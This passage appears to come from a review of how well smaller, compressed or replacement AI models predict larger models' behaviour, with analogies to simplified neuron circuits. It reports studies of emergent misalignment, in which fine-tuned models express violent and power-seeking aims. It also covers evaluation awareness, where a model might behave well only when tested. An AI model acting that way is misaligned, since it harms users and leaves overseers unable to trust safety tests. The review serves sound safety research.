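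Match rates have risen in some later studies, but they are hard to compare. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7 per cent agreement between a model with 0.6 billion weights and its replacement, on prompts written for the paper's own tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, still gives a rate of about 50 per cent for varied text.

Approximating each layer of a network accurately does not guarantee that the full model's predictions will match the original's. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compared transcoders with a simpler method that keeps a layer's original units but lets only a few be active. The transcoders reconstructed each layer about as well as some versions of this method, but they changed the full model's predictions substantially more than any of those versions did.

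Researchers can look for such problems by replacing only some of the layers, as in the staged replacement of the rat circuit. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) did this with substitute layers that capture how extra reasoning training had changed a model. Every mixture of substitute and original layers stayed closer to the original model than the full set of substitutes did. This suggests that the full set did not work only because later substitutes compensated for the errors of earlier ones. Without one part of the training objective, the internal signals still looked accurate, but the mixtures did much worse.

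### Does the copy work for the same reasons?

A replacement model can produce the same output as the original model through different steps, much as the point-neuron circuits matched firing rates but not the balance of inputs. To check for this, researchers suppress or strengthen a feature in the original model and see whether the model changes as the replacement predicts. In one experiment, Anthropic's researchers replaced features for Texas with features for California, and the model named Sacramento as the state capital instead of Austin.

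More systematic checks gave mixed results. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed one feature and measured the effect on another, the predicted and actual effects had a rank correlation of 0.72. They also applied the same disturbance to the local replacement model and to the original. One layer later, the two responses were similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The case studies used coarser tests, in which the group usually changed several related features at once and chose the layer where the change had the most effect.

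*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that an explanation drawn from a replacement model first of all explains the replacement. It also acknowledges the value of measuring an intervention's effects in the original model, because a replacement with the wrong mechanism would tend to predict effects that do not appear there.

Some wrong mechanisms may pass this check. Suppose the original works out a fact in two steps: a signal for Dallas produces a signal for Texas, which produces the answer Austin. A cross-layer feature for Dallas can write to every later layer, so it could supply both the Texas and Austin signals directly, without a link between them. This shortcut uses fewer active features, so the training penalty on active features can favour it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrated this kind of shortcut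 in a toy network whose true steps were known, and found preliminary signs of it in real language models. Suppressing the Dallas feature would change the answer under either mechanism, so an experimenter would have to intervene on the Texas signal to tell them apart.

Intervention scores can also mislead. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size extracted from a model. A common test keeps a circuit and replaces the computation around it. This test sometimes gave a higher score to the circuit that reproduced the intact model less well. The replacement sends the circuit unusual inputs, so the score partly measures how the circuit responds to them.

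Results may also fail to carry over to other models. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyming word before it writes a line of verse, and they located features for the planned word at the preceding line break. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) repeated the intervention on small open models. The effects followed the same pattern, but no method recovered the features at the line break. Looking only at the effects would have suggested that the finding had replicated.

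### Outside the data used to build the copy

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small language models on tasks such as matching brackets, then simplified the models' internal signals by keeping only the main directions of variation or by grouping similar signals. The simplified versions matched the originals well on familiar kinds of input but less well on systematically different ones, where they sometimes failed although the original succeeded and sometimes did better than the original.

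A follow-up, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), suggests one reason. A small network had learned one easy and one hard property of its inputs. When researchers kept only the two main directions of variation in the network's signals, it still recognised the easy property perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. It needed at least four directions to do better. The easy property accounted for more of the variation, although the network relied on both properties. A simplification that keeps only the largest signals can therefore remove information the network needs.

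### When a copy is good enough

Many compressed copies give good estimates of how often the original model refuses. None of Kaya's 8-bit copies changed a refusal rate significantly after correction for the number of tests. Large models may tolerate more compression than small ones. In Ferrara (2026), *QuantiBias*, Qwen3.6-27B refused about 98 per cent of directly harmful requests at every level tested, from 16 bits per weight down to 1.1. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 95 to 88 per cent.

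Ferrara's own warning is about bias. An independent judge found an unsolicited stereotype in roughly a quarter of the compressed copies' answers to open-ended questions, even though the copies passed the usual multiple-choice test for bias. But the judge found that the rate stayed nearly flat from about 5 bits down to 1, and Ferrara treats any rise with compression as unproven. The finding is better evidence that the usual tests miss some bias than that compression makes bias worse.

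The overall rate can stay steady even when many individual decisions change. Nothing Kaya measured predicted which copies would shift, so each copy needs its own comparison with the original. Changes in rare behaviour are even harder to detect. If a copy gives a dangerous answer to one request in 1,000, ten times as often as its original, a test of 562 requests (the larger of Kaya's two sets) will more likely than not produce no dangerous answer from either model. The studies above could measure changes because they used requests on which the models often fail.

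Replacement models can be useful with much lower fidelity, provided that researchers use them to generate hypotheses and test each one on the original. A 50 per cent match rate does not undermine the evidence for a mechanism that has passed a well-chosen intervention. It matters much more when someone searches a replacement model for a dangerous mechanism and finds none, because the features may have failed to capture it. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a disguised request to write malware. Their analysis found almost only error terms at the disguised words, so they could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

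## Smaller AI models used to forecast larger ones

Before training a large model, developers cannot compress it or replace its layers with readable features. Instead, they usually train several smaller models and use them to forecast how the large one will turn out. Like a shrunken network of neurons, these models have fewer units, not simpler ones. But each model learns its own weights, so the limit on shrinking a randomly wired network does not directly apply. Because the models have no matching parts, researchers compare whole models on a chosen observable and look for a trend.

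### From several sizes to a forecast

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train models of several sizes in the same way and measure the same observable in each.
2. Fit a curve that relates the observable to size.
3. Extend the curve to the size of the large model and record the forecast.
4. Train the large model and compare.

The last step is the most expensive, and without it the forecast is untested.

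The curve is usually a power law. For language models the observable is most often the *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form, here with simpler symbols:

$$L(N,D)=\epsilon+\frac{a}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{b}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the amount of training data. The constant $\epsilon$ is the loss that would remain no matter how large $N$ and $D$ became. Each doubling of $N$ or $D$ shrinks the corresponding term by a constant factor.

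For a numerical example, take a simpler curve from Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*. A *safety probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's internal signals and flags, for instance, harmful requests. Wu and Wei measure its error $E$ as one minus the area under the curve, which is the chance that the probe ranks a harmful example below a harmless one. They trained probes to tell true statements from false ones in seven sizes of the Qwen2.5 model. With a million labelled examples, the error followed

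$$E(N)=A\,N^{-\alpha},\qquad A=0.15,\quad \alpha=0.22$$

where $N$ is in billions of weights. Doubling the size multiplies the error by $2^{-0.22}$, or 0.86. At 72 billion weights, the largest size they measured, the formula gives 0.059 and the measured error was 0.056. For a hypothetical relative ten times larger, it forecasts $0.15\times720^{-0.22}\approx0.035$. If the exponent were off by two standard errors and the curve pivoted about the middle of the measured sizes, the forecast could be anywhere from 0.029 to 0.043.

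### How well will a safety probe work?

Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 models from five families, none trained as a chat assistant. They built six datasets of closely matched pairs, such as two statements about the same person's military service that differ only in the branch. They tested forecasts in the three families with at least four sizes (Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4). In each family, they fitted the curves to three or more of the smallest models and predicted the probe error for the next size up.

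The forecast was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72 per cent of cases and within 0.05 in 97 per cent. A straight line through the two largest models in the fit, as someone might draw by eye, came within 0.02 in 54 per cent. Forecasts were more accurate when the fit included more model sizes. For Qwen2.5, 7 of 12 forecasts were within 0.02 with three sizes, and 10 of 12 with six.

These are good results for a method that needs no probe on the larger model, but a prediction error of 0.02 is not always small. Curves fitted to Qwen2.5 models of up to 14 billion weights predicted a probe error of 0.065 at 32 billion, and 0.02 is almost a third of that. The next size up is also a short step, often little more than a doubling. The slope differs between families too, with each doubling in size multiplying the probe error by 0.76 in Qwen3.5 but by 0.93 in Ministral-3. Over five doublings, the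 probe error would fall to about a quarter of its starting value in Qwen3.5 and to 70 per cent in Ministral-3, so a developer cannot rely on a slope measured on someone else's models.

The study also covers the number of labelled examples, $D$:

$$E(N,D)=E(N)+\big(0.5-E(N)\big)\frac{B}{B+D\sqrt N}$$

With no labels the error is 0.5, which is chance. As labels are added, it falls towards a floor, $E(N)$, set by the model's size. For Qwen2.5, $B$ is 3,400, so a probe on the 7-billion-weight model has a predicted error of about 0.14 with 10,000 labels and 0.10 with 100,000, and further labels hardly help. Wu and Wei used the formula to decide whether more labels or a larger model would reach a target error with less computation. The choice was correct in 73 per cent of 45 cases, compared with 58 per cent for the best of the four other rules they tried.

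The curves predict the error of a monitoring tool, called a probe. In the sycophancy dataset, for example, the researchers wrote conversations in which an assistant agrees with a user's claim, and the probe had to detect whether the claim was false. A low error means the model's internal signals clearly separate false claims from true ones, but it doesn't measure how often the model itself would flatter a user.

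### Rankings and test scores

Developers more often use small models to choose between options, such as two collections of training text. They train a small model on each collection, then train the large model on the collection that produced the better small model. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) examined when this works in *Signal and Noise*, using 25 collections of text and models of up to about a billion weights. For each of the 300 pairs of collections, they checked whether the same collection produced the better model at both small and large sizes. The share of pairs for which it did is called *decision accuracy*, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

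The answer depended heavily on the benchmark, the standard test used to score the models. A benchmark ranks models reliably if their scores are well spread out compared with the random wobble in a single model's score during training. Heineman and colleagues divide one by the other:

$$\text{signal-to-noise}=\frac{(m_{max}-m_{min})/\bar m}{s/\bar c}$$

Here $m$ stands for the final scores of the different models, with mean $\bar m$. The last few scores from one model's training run have mean $\bar c$ and standard deviation $s$. If the models score from 40 to 50 per cent, with an average of 45, and one model's last few scores average 45 with a standard deviation of 1, the ratio is 10. Across benchmarks, this ratio correlated with decision accuracy at 0.79, but neither the spread between models nor the variation within a run predicted it well alone.

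Heineman and colleagues then replaced the usual scores with *bits per byte*, which measures how low a probability a model assigns to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. The table compares the two measures. The rankings of models with 150 million weights are used to predict the rankings of models with a billion. The forecast error is the percentage by which curves fitted to models of up to a billion weights missed the score of a 13-billion-weight model.

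| Benchmark | Decision accuracy: usual score | Decision accuracy: bits per byte | Forecast error: usual score | Forecast error: bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 89.0% | 92.0% | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| HellaSwag (sentence endings) | 74.3% | 95.3% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 46.0% | 76.7% | 38.6% | 5.9% |
| Minerva MATH (harder maths) | 51.0% | 90.0% | 11.9% | 1.9% |
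| HumanEval (programming) | 74.3% | 95.7% | 9.2% | 7.9% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 73.3% | 72.7% | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| SQuAD (reading) | 59.7% | 61.7% | 7.6% | 27.8% |

With the usual scores, small models were no better than chance at ranking training text for maths, because they solve so few problems that the scores are mostly noise. Bits per byte still shows progress, because a model can assign steadily higher probability to the correct answer long before it can produce it. Using bits per byte raised decision accuracy on 90 per cent of the benchmarks but reduced forecast error on only 73 per cent. Decision accuracy uses the same measure at both sizes, so the 90 per cent refers to predicting which larger model will assign higher probability to correct answers. In maths, that need not be the model that solves more problems.

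Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, tried to predict the large model's score directly. They first show that as a model with a billion weights trained on more text, its accuracy on 500 maths problems drifted slightly downward, while larger models trained on the same text improved steadily. Extending the small model's trend would therefore have predicted the wrong direction for the larger ones.

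Their method, rBridge, changes what the small model has to do. A much stronger model first writes out its reasoning for each problem. The researchers then measure how improbable the small model finds each piece of that reasoning, and weight the pieces by the stronger model's confidence in them. A piece $i$ contributes

$$-\,w_i\log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the small model's probability and $w_i$ the weight. The weights are meant to emphasise the steps that matter for the solution over formatting and turns of phrase.

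rBridge used proxy models with under 100 million weights to rank 25 training datasets for a model with 1.2 billion weights, with 80.8 per cent decision accuracy. It needed at least 100 times less computation than the best alternative to reach the same accuracy. This result is an average over two benchmarks of science and commonsense questions, because scores on the harder maths were too noisy even for the 1.2-billion-weight model.

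The researchers also paired a model of 1 billion weights with models of 13 billion and 32 billion at 15 stages of training. They fitted a curve to some of the stages and predicted the large model's score at the rest, with an average error of 1.3 to 1.5 points over six benchmarks. Fitting the curve requires scores from the large model, so this is only partly a forecast. In a harder test, they fitted the curve to models trained on one collection of text and applied it unchanged to models trained on another. The errors stayed low, but the researchers had the resources to try only one new collection, with a large model of 7 billion weights.

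### When a curve stops being reliable

All these successes depend on a regular trend, which many abilities lack. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18. On the other 28, performance fell as models improved, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or was too noisy or showed too little trend to extrapolate.

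The pattern could also change with details of the experiment. On one test of commonsense, performance rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which used different models and a different number of answer choices. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one study seemed to show no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes predicting performance on such tasks reliably as a challenge. It mentions some tasks on which performance falls at first and later recovers as models grow, so extrapolating from small models would wrongly predict further decline.

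Loss is much easier to predict than task scores, but forecasting it from very small models takes more care than most researchers have given it. In the 2026 study, Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted curves to models of 4 to 34 million weights and checked them on models of up to 268 million. The result depended mainly on how thoroughly they tuned the training settings. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they saw no usable curve. With 64 they saw a curve but could not extend it accurately to larger models, and with 256 they could. Small models were more sensitive to these settings. Only 7.9 per cent of random combinations came close to the best loss at 4 million weights, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. A badly tuned small model therefore exaggerates the advantage of a larger one and distorts the curve.

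Even a well-tuned curve becomes unreliable far from the data, because small models say little about $\epsilon$. The following made-up example shows how much this matters. Let $n$ be a model's size as a multiple of the smallest one tested, and compare two curves:

$$L_1=1+2\,n^{-0.2},\qquad L_2=1.5+1.5\,n^{-0.29}$$

| Size $n$ | $L_1$ | $L_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.74 | 2.73 |
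| 4 | 2.52 | 2.50 |
| 8 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| 1,000 | 1.50 | 1.70 |

The curves stay within 0.02 of each other up to an eightfold increase, and ordinary variation between training runs could hide that difference. At a thousandfold increase, they differ by 0.2. The same problem arose when the 2026 group compared two designs that place a stabilising step at different points in the network. One design was better at every size near the data. The other would eventually overtake it if each curve had its own $\epsilon$, but not if they shared one. The group based its recommendation on the sizes it had measured and on how hard each design was to tune.

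### Reproducing the failures of large models

Small models can also be used to study a failure that has appeared only in large ones. By 2023, teams training the largest models had reported runs in which learning slowed or broke down, although smaller models trained normally with the same settings. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023), Wortsman, Liu and colleagues at Google DeepMind reproduced these breakdowns in small models by raising the *learning rate*, which controls how far each training step moves the weights.

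One training failure involved the attention layers, which compute a score for each pair of positions in the text and turn the scores into proportions. In an earlier image model with 22 billion weights, these scores grew so large that each position drew on just one other, and training failed. Wortsman and colleagues found the same growth in models a thousand times smaller than their largest ones when the learning rate was high enough. Larger models failed at lower learning rates, so a rate that was safe for a small model could be unsafe for a large one, and raising the rate made the small model fail too. Rescaling the signals before computing the scores, which had fixed the problem in the large image model, worked equally well in the small ones.

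Every model whose largest attention score exceeded about 10,000 had failed. The group then used a curve fitted to smaller models to predict that a model with 4.8 billion weights would cross that value at a learning rate of 0.01. They trained it, and it failed as predicted, with a largest score close to the forecast.

Trends in the models' internal signals also revealed a poorly documented problem. The *gradients*, which the training algorithm uses to adjust each weight, shrank as models grew and were approaching a small constant that the algorithm adds to avoid dividing by zero. If the gradients fell below that constant, the weights would barely change. Reducing the constant from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-15}$ improved the 4.8-billion-weight model.

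Other researchers have since extended the learning-rate comparison to several more training algorithms. Wortsman and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models were more sensitive to the learning rate, while a 2026 study of very small models found that the larger ones were less sensitive to their settings overall. These findings may be compatible because the two studies measured sensitivity differently. The 2023 study averaged the damage over a thousandfold range of learning rates, including rates high enough to make a large model fail. The 2026 study counted how many random combinations of several settings came close to the best result. A large model could have more good settings and still fail worse at extreme learning rates, though neither study tested this explanation.

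As in the heating experiments on crabs, the experimenters changed the operating conditions to expose a weakness instead of waiting for it to appear. This worked partly because they knew which failure to look for and could track an internal quantity as the failure approached. They studied only gradual breakdowns and excluded sudden spikes in the loss.

### Misbehaviour that appears at some sizes

Researchers have few internal measures of harmful conduct as clear as an attention score, so they mostly measure the behaviour itself. The most thorough recent comparison across sizes concerns *emergent misalignment*. Developers often *fine-tune* a finished model, training it further on a small, specialised dataset. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began to express violent and power-seeking aims in answers unrelated to code. Turner and colleagues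 (2025) then produced the effect with other data, including bad medical and risky financial advice, as Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recount in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied the effect in GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion weights. They fine-tuned each open model twice on insecure code and twice on secure code, with different random seeds. Each model then completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and another AI model scored the completions from 0 to 10. Subtracting the insecure model's average score from the secure model's separates the harm done by the insecure code from any harm done by fine-tuning in general.

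| Model | Billions of weights | Loss of alignment, by run | Clear effect in |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 and 4.42 | both runs |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 and 2.29 | one run |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 and 1.21 | both runs |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 and 2.06 | one run |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 and 1.00 | one run |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 | near zero in the smallest | neither run |

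GPT-4o, which has 200 billion parameters by an outside estimate, lost 2.38 points of alignment after training on insecure code. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the seven other models, gained 0.97 points. Overall, the correlation between model size and loss of alignment was 0.67.

A developer who had tested only the smallest models would have forecast almost no effect at 671 billion weights. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest a threshold at about 200 billion, but there is little evidence for a particular threshold, since only four of the models are that large and two of these are versions of the same one. One of those two, DeepSeek-V3.1, lost twice as much alignment on average as its base version, which has the same number of weights, so size is not the whole explanation. Models that were better aligned to begin with tended to lose more.

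When the researchers instead fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, and the correlation with size rose to 0.90. Small models were therefore informative proxies when the training data was medical advice, but nearly useless when it was insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a similar contrast within the Qwen3 family. Chua and colleagues (2025) found misalignment in about 42 per cent of Qwen3-32B's answers after medical training, at most 9 per cent for the version with 8 billion weights, and none in Qwen3-32B after training on insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite Dickson and colleagues (2025), who found a weak tendency for larger models to be less misaligned among models of 1 to 32 billion weights. That result could easily be chance, but it would have misled anyone who extrapolated from it.

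The length of training mattered too. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 per cent of the coding task after 8 of about 40 training steps but showed no sign of misalignment until later. If misalignment takes more steps to appear in small models, comparing models after a fixed number of steps would make the small ones look safer than they are.

Li and colleagues found a way to forecast the effect that does not depend on model size. In models of 14 to 32 billion weights, they used the model's internal signals before fine-tuning to measure how similar each test question was to the fine-tuning data. The further a question was from that data, the less evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data. Format, which a curve based only on size also leaves out, had a large effect too. Rewriting advice as code, or code as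 advice, without changing its content reduced misaligned answers by 52.5 per cent on average.

### Does a larger model know that it is being tested?

Researchers disagree about how evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a safety test from ordinary use, changes with model size. A model with this ability might behave well only during the test. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) used probes to measure how clearly the internal signals of 15 models, with 0.27 to 70 billion weights, separated the two situations. The paper reports that the separation grew with size as a power law, which would allow forecasts for larger models. However, it left out the Qwen models, which did not follow the trend, because they were suspected of having seen test material during training. Of the four remaining families, one had a single model and two had two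 each, so only Gemma 3 could show much about growth within a family, and its largest model did not fit the family's pattern.

Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, measured more model sizes within each family, including Qwen 2.5, and found no common curve. Manek also asked each model directly whether a given text came from a test. In both columns below, chance is 50 per cent.

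| Model | Billions of weights | Probe's area under the curve | Correct when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 75.6% | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 66.0% | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 | 58.6% | 50.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 71.1% | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 79.2% | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 69.0% | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 | 75.4% | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 | 73.0% | 58.8% |

In Gemma 2, the trait weakened on both measures as the models got larger, while in Qwen 2.5 it went up and down. Two checks found no sign that the models had memorised the test, but they could not rule out broader exposure to writing about AI testing. Manek tested different generations of Gemma and Llama than the earlier paper did, so the results undermine the claim of a general law but do not refute the paper's measurements.

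Wu and Wei's probes improved much more regularly with model size than the evaluation-awareness probes did. A likely reason is that Wu and Wei trained theirs on up to a million examples and tested them on more of the same kind, while the evaluation-awareness probes were trained on 203 pairs of prompts and tested on a different dataset. Neither measure in the table shows whether a model would act differently during a test.

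### Smooth trends and sudden changes

Those who trust small proxies can argue that many sudden changes come from how researchers score models. Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a problem right. If it gets each step right independently with probability $q$, it solves the problem with probability $q^{20}$.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of solving the problem |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% |
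| 90% | 12% |
| 97% | 54% |

The underlying skill improves steadily, while the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. Bits per byte and rBridge both work by measuring something closer to the individual steps. Evidence also suggests that loss carries most of the relevant information. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that models trained on the same data have much the same abilities once they reach the same loss, whatever their size or design.

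This argument is strong but incomplete for abilities, since the 2025 study of 46 tasks notes that some jumps persist when researchers change the measure. It is much weaker for harmful conduct. Schreiber and Goldstein scored alignment on a graded scale, and the smallest models still showed almost no misalignment after training on insecure code. Loss on the original training text could not have forecast this result either, because the misbehaviour came from later fine-tuning and varied with the content, format and length of that fine-tuning.

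Testing a handful of model sizes cannot distinguish a behaviour that appears abruptly at a threshold from one that rises steadily but is hidden by noise. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-Base were each affected in one run out of two, which looks more like the early part of a gradual rise than a threshold not yet reached. Even so, a developer who sees no misbehaviour in small models has the same trouble predicting it in larger ones, whether the rise is sudden or too faint to detect. Estimating rare events from few queries is a separate difficulty.

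The evidence justifies using small models to predict a larger model's loss, the error of a probe and which training method will work better, as long as the larger model is only modestly larger and someone has checked earlier forecasts in the same model family. A trend in misbehaviour among small models is a reason to look for the same behaviour in the large one, but the lack of such a trend is weak evidence that the large model is safe. A developer could get stronger evidence by fine-tuning a model close to the intended size on the same data and testing it at several stages of training.

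## How far the neuron tests carry over to AI proxies

The case for learning about AI proxies from surrogate neurons comes down to a short argument:

1. Surrogate neurons often keep a circuit's average activity but lose its correlations, the spread of activity across cells or its margin of stability.
2. Developers also fit AI proxies to averages and check them against averages.
3. Agreement on averages is therefore weak evidence about safety-relevant behaviour.

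No published study seems to make this argument explicitly or use surrogate-neuron experiments to judge AI proxies. The closest is the roadmap by Mineault and colleagues, but it proposes using detailed brain models to simulate human minds rather than to check AI systems.

### Testing the premises

Most of the evidence for the first premise comes from two cortical circuits. Correlations did not extend as far in the simplified rat circuit, and fewer cells fired spontaneously in the simplified mouse circuit. But the rat circuit's transition to synchronous bursts barely shifted, and failed fits may explain some of that circuit's losses. Two circuits are too few to justify the word "often" in the premise. The premise is better supported for networks with fewer synapses, because there is a mathematical limit on how far a modeller can shrink a network and still preserve its correlations.

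The second premise is true of some proxies. Researchers train replacement layers to reduce an average error, and developers often accept a compressed copy because its average score has hardly changed. But a small language model usually isn't fitted to a larger one. Even so, *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that small models' predictions often correlated strongly with large models' on individual examples. On two tasks, the small and large models' average predictions were closely related even though the small models' accuracy was no better than guessing.

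A crude substitute can also preserve how a network responds to disturbance. In *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026) built a linear model with only 32 dimensions that, within a given context, reproduced almost perfectly how GPT-2-large's output shifts when someone adds a signal at each layer. The agreement was closer for larger GPT-2 models, but the whole family is small and old by current standards.

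The conclusion is also too broad. If the average is the rate of a harmful behaviour that is common enough to count, agreement is good evidence about that rate. It is weak evidence about anything the average leaves out, such as which requests a model refuses or what an agent does when a tool fails. Tests on compressed copies have already found large changes in individual refusals while the overall refusal rate stayed steady, so this narrower conclusion doesn't need support from the neuron experiments, which are more useful for suggesting tests than for predicting their results.

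### Where the comparison breaks down

A detailed neuron model only approximates a real cell, so a simplified version can match it perfectly and still be wrong about the brain. A large AI network is the actual system developers want to predict, and they can run it directly, often thousands of times, whereas detailed cortical circuits are slow to simulate. Comparing a proxy with its target is therefore easier and more conclusive in AI, although test conditions still differ from those of real use.

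A small language model trained from scratch is much less like a surrogate neuron than a compressed copy of a larger model is. When a modeller replaces every cell in a fixed circuit, any new error must come from the replacement. If a small model trained from scratch behaves differently from a larger one, the difference can't be traced to a missing part, so the staged replacement used in the rat circuit has no equivalent here.

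Language models also have no spiking rhythm, and nobody has found a setting that, like calcium in the rat circuit, abruptly changes their activity at a known value. But some models work as *agents*, which carry out a task by taking a series of actions. An agent's outputs do affect its later inputs, because each action changes the files, messages or error reports it reads next.

This feedback need not make errors grow out of control. *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Fan, Tan and colleagues, 2026) analyses mathematically how errors build up over a series of tool calls. In this theory, the total error grows in proportion to the number of calls rather than compounding. The theory covers how a single agent distorts information, but not how groups of agents react to one another.

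### Which lessons survive

In both fields, it is important to choose the observable first. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* argues that a reduced model can be adequate for a question about the population without predicting individual spikes, and that accurate individual spikes don't make a model adequate if it gets the population wrong.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents and their 4-bit copies three times on each of 115 programming problems. The smallest agent succeeded in 27 attempts and its copy in 25. But in 17 of its successful attempts the original ran no code, whereas the copy ran code in every attempt that succeeded. A developer interested only in correct programs could ignore this change, but if running code is the risky step, the copy needs a new safety check.

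The second lesson is to let the system run freely. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes an experiment that resembles a circuit of neurons. Seventeen AI agents each controlled a point on a circle. At every step, each agent read a description of the others' positions and chose to move forward, stay or move back, with no instruction to line up. The starting positions and rules of motion stayed the same, and only the description changed. It was either six summary numbers or a histogram.

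GPT agents lined up in all 12 runs when given summary numbers and in none when given histograms. Claude agents did the reverse when each move was large. Ezaki and colleagues also tested single agents by showing them fixed arrangements of the others. In these tests, Claude agents reading summary numbers tended to move towards a cluster, which ought to help them line up, but in the runs they did not line up when each move was large, so testing one step at a time would have been misleading. Ezaki and colleagues note that replaying fixed states cannot test feedback. They propose fitting a simpler model to the agents' responses and letting it generate new runs under conditions not used in the fit, which is the same test that a surrogate neuron needs.

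A compressed agent can also get into situations that its original never meets. *SteerDistill* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a copy that tried to read a file before entering the right directory. Data collected without the copy's own actions may contain no such mistake to learn from. Bad luck alone does not explain these mistakes, because when one copy got four fresh attempts from the point where it had gone wrong, it found a correct action in only 9.6 per cent of cases.

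Free running matters less for ordinary conversation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI forecast misbehaviour by regenerating only the next reply in real conversations (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

Disturbing the system is also useful in both fields. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that solve a simulated customer's problem by calling software tools. A 4-bit copy of Gemma-4-31B scored 65.4 per cent on telephone-service tasks, and the original scored 66.7. But the test allowed ten failed calls before ending a task. Recalculating the scores with only two failures allowed widened the gap from 1.3 points to 16.7.

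The advice to measure the distance to a transition applies more loosely to AI agents, because they have no known critical point. A developer can still measure how much worse conditions must get before an agent's success rate collapses.

Other results from neurons are only suggestive. The simplified rat circuit was too stable, but compressed models can become either more or less likely to refuse harmful requests. Crab circuits respond differently after exposure to potassium. This is a reason to test agents after long sessions, but it isn't evidence that compression matters more after long sessions. Nothing in a language model clearly corresponds to the distance over which correlations spread through cortex.

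### A test for an agent and its compressed copy

Suppose a developer has tested an agent thoroughly and wants to know whether the results also hold for a 4-bit copy. The procedure below combines the lessons from circuits with the methods of Jang and colleagues. The developer should set the margins according to how much harm a difference between the agent and its copy could do.

1. Before running anything, list the observables and the largest acceptable difference for each. Include task success, each kind of failed action, how the agent solves tasks, and harmful actions. Pass this step only if every observable has a margin.
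2. Run the original twice on the same tasks. Pass if the two runs differ by less than a third of each margin. Otherwise, add more tasks.
3. Give both models the same histories and compare their next actions. Reject the copy if a difference clearly exceeds its margin, but do not accept it on this test alone.
4. Let both agents run freely from the same starting points, with simulated tools and the same simulated user. Pass if the entire 95 per cent confidence interval for each difference lies within its margin.
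5. Make conditions worse without retuning the copy. Allow fewer errors, make tools fail, lengthen the sessions and give unusual instructions. Pass if the copy still meets the criterion in step 4 at every level.
6. Keep making conditions worse until success falls below a chosen level, such as 50 per cent. Pass if the copy does not reach that level before the original.
7. For each harmful action, pass if the upper confidence limit on the copy's rate is below the highest rate the developer can accept.

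Step 4 requires more than a non-significant difference. In Mehboob and colleagues' study, the largest agent's accuracy fell from 13.9 to 10.7 per cent with one kind of compression. The fall was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but a real loss of that size remained quite possible. Repeated runs of one task also tend to succeed or fail together, so the developer should calculate the interval by resampling whole tasks instead of single runs.

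The Gemma copy shows how the procedure would work. Jang and colleagues used a margin of 7.5 points for task success, and the table also uses this margin for the other observables.

| Check | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated run | Scores about 1.5 points apart | Pass |
| Task success | Original 66.7%, copy 65.4% | Pass |
| Calls to tools the agent does not have | Original 19.5%, copy 38.3% | Fail |
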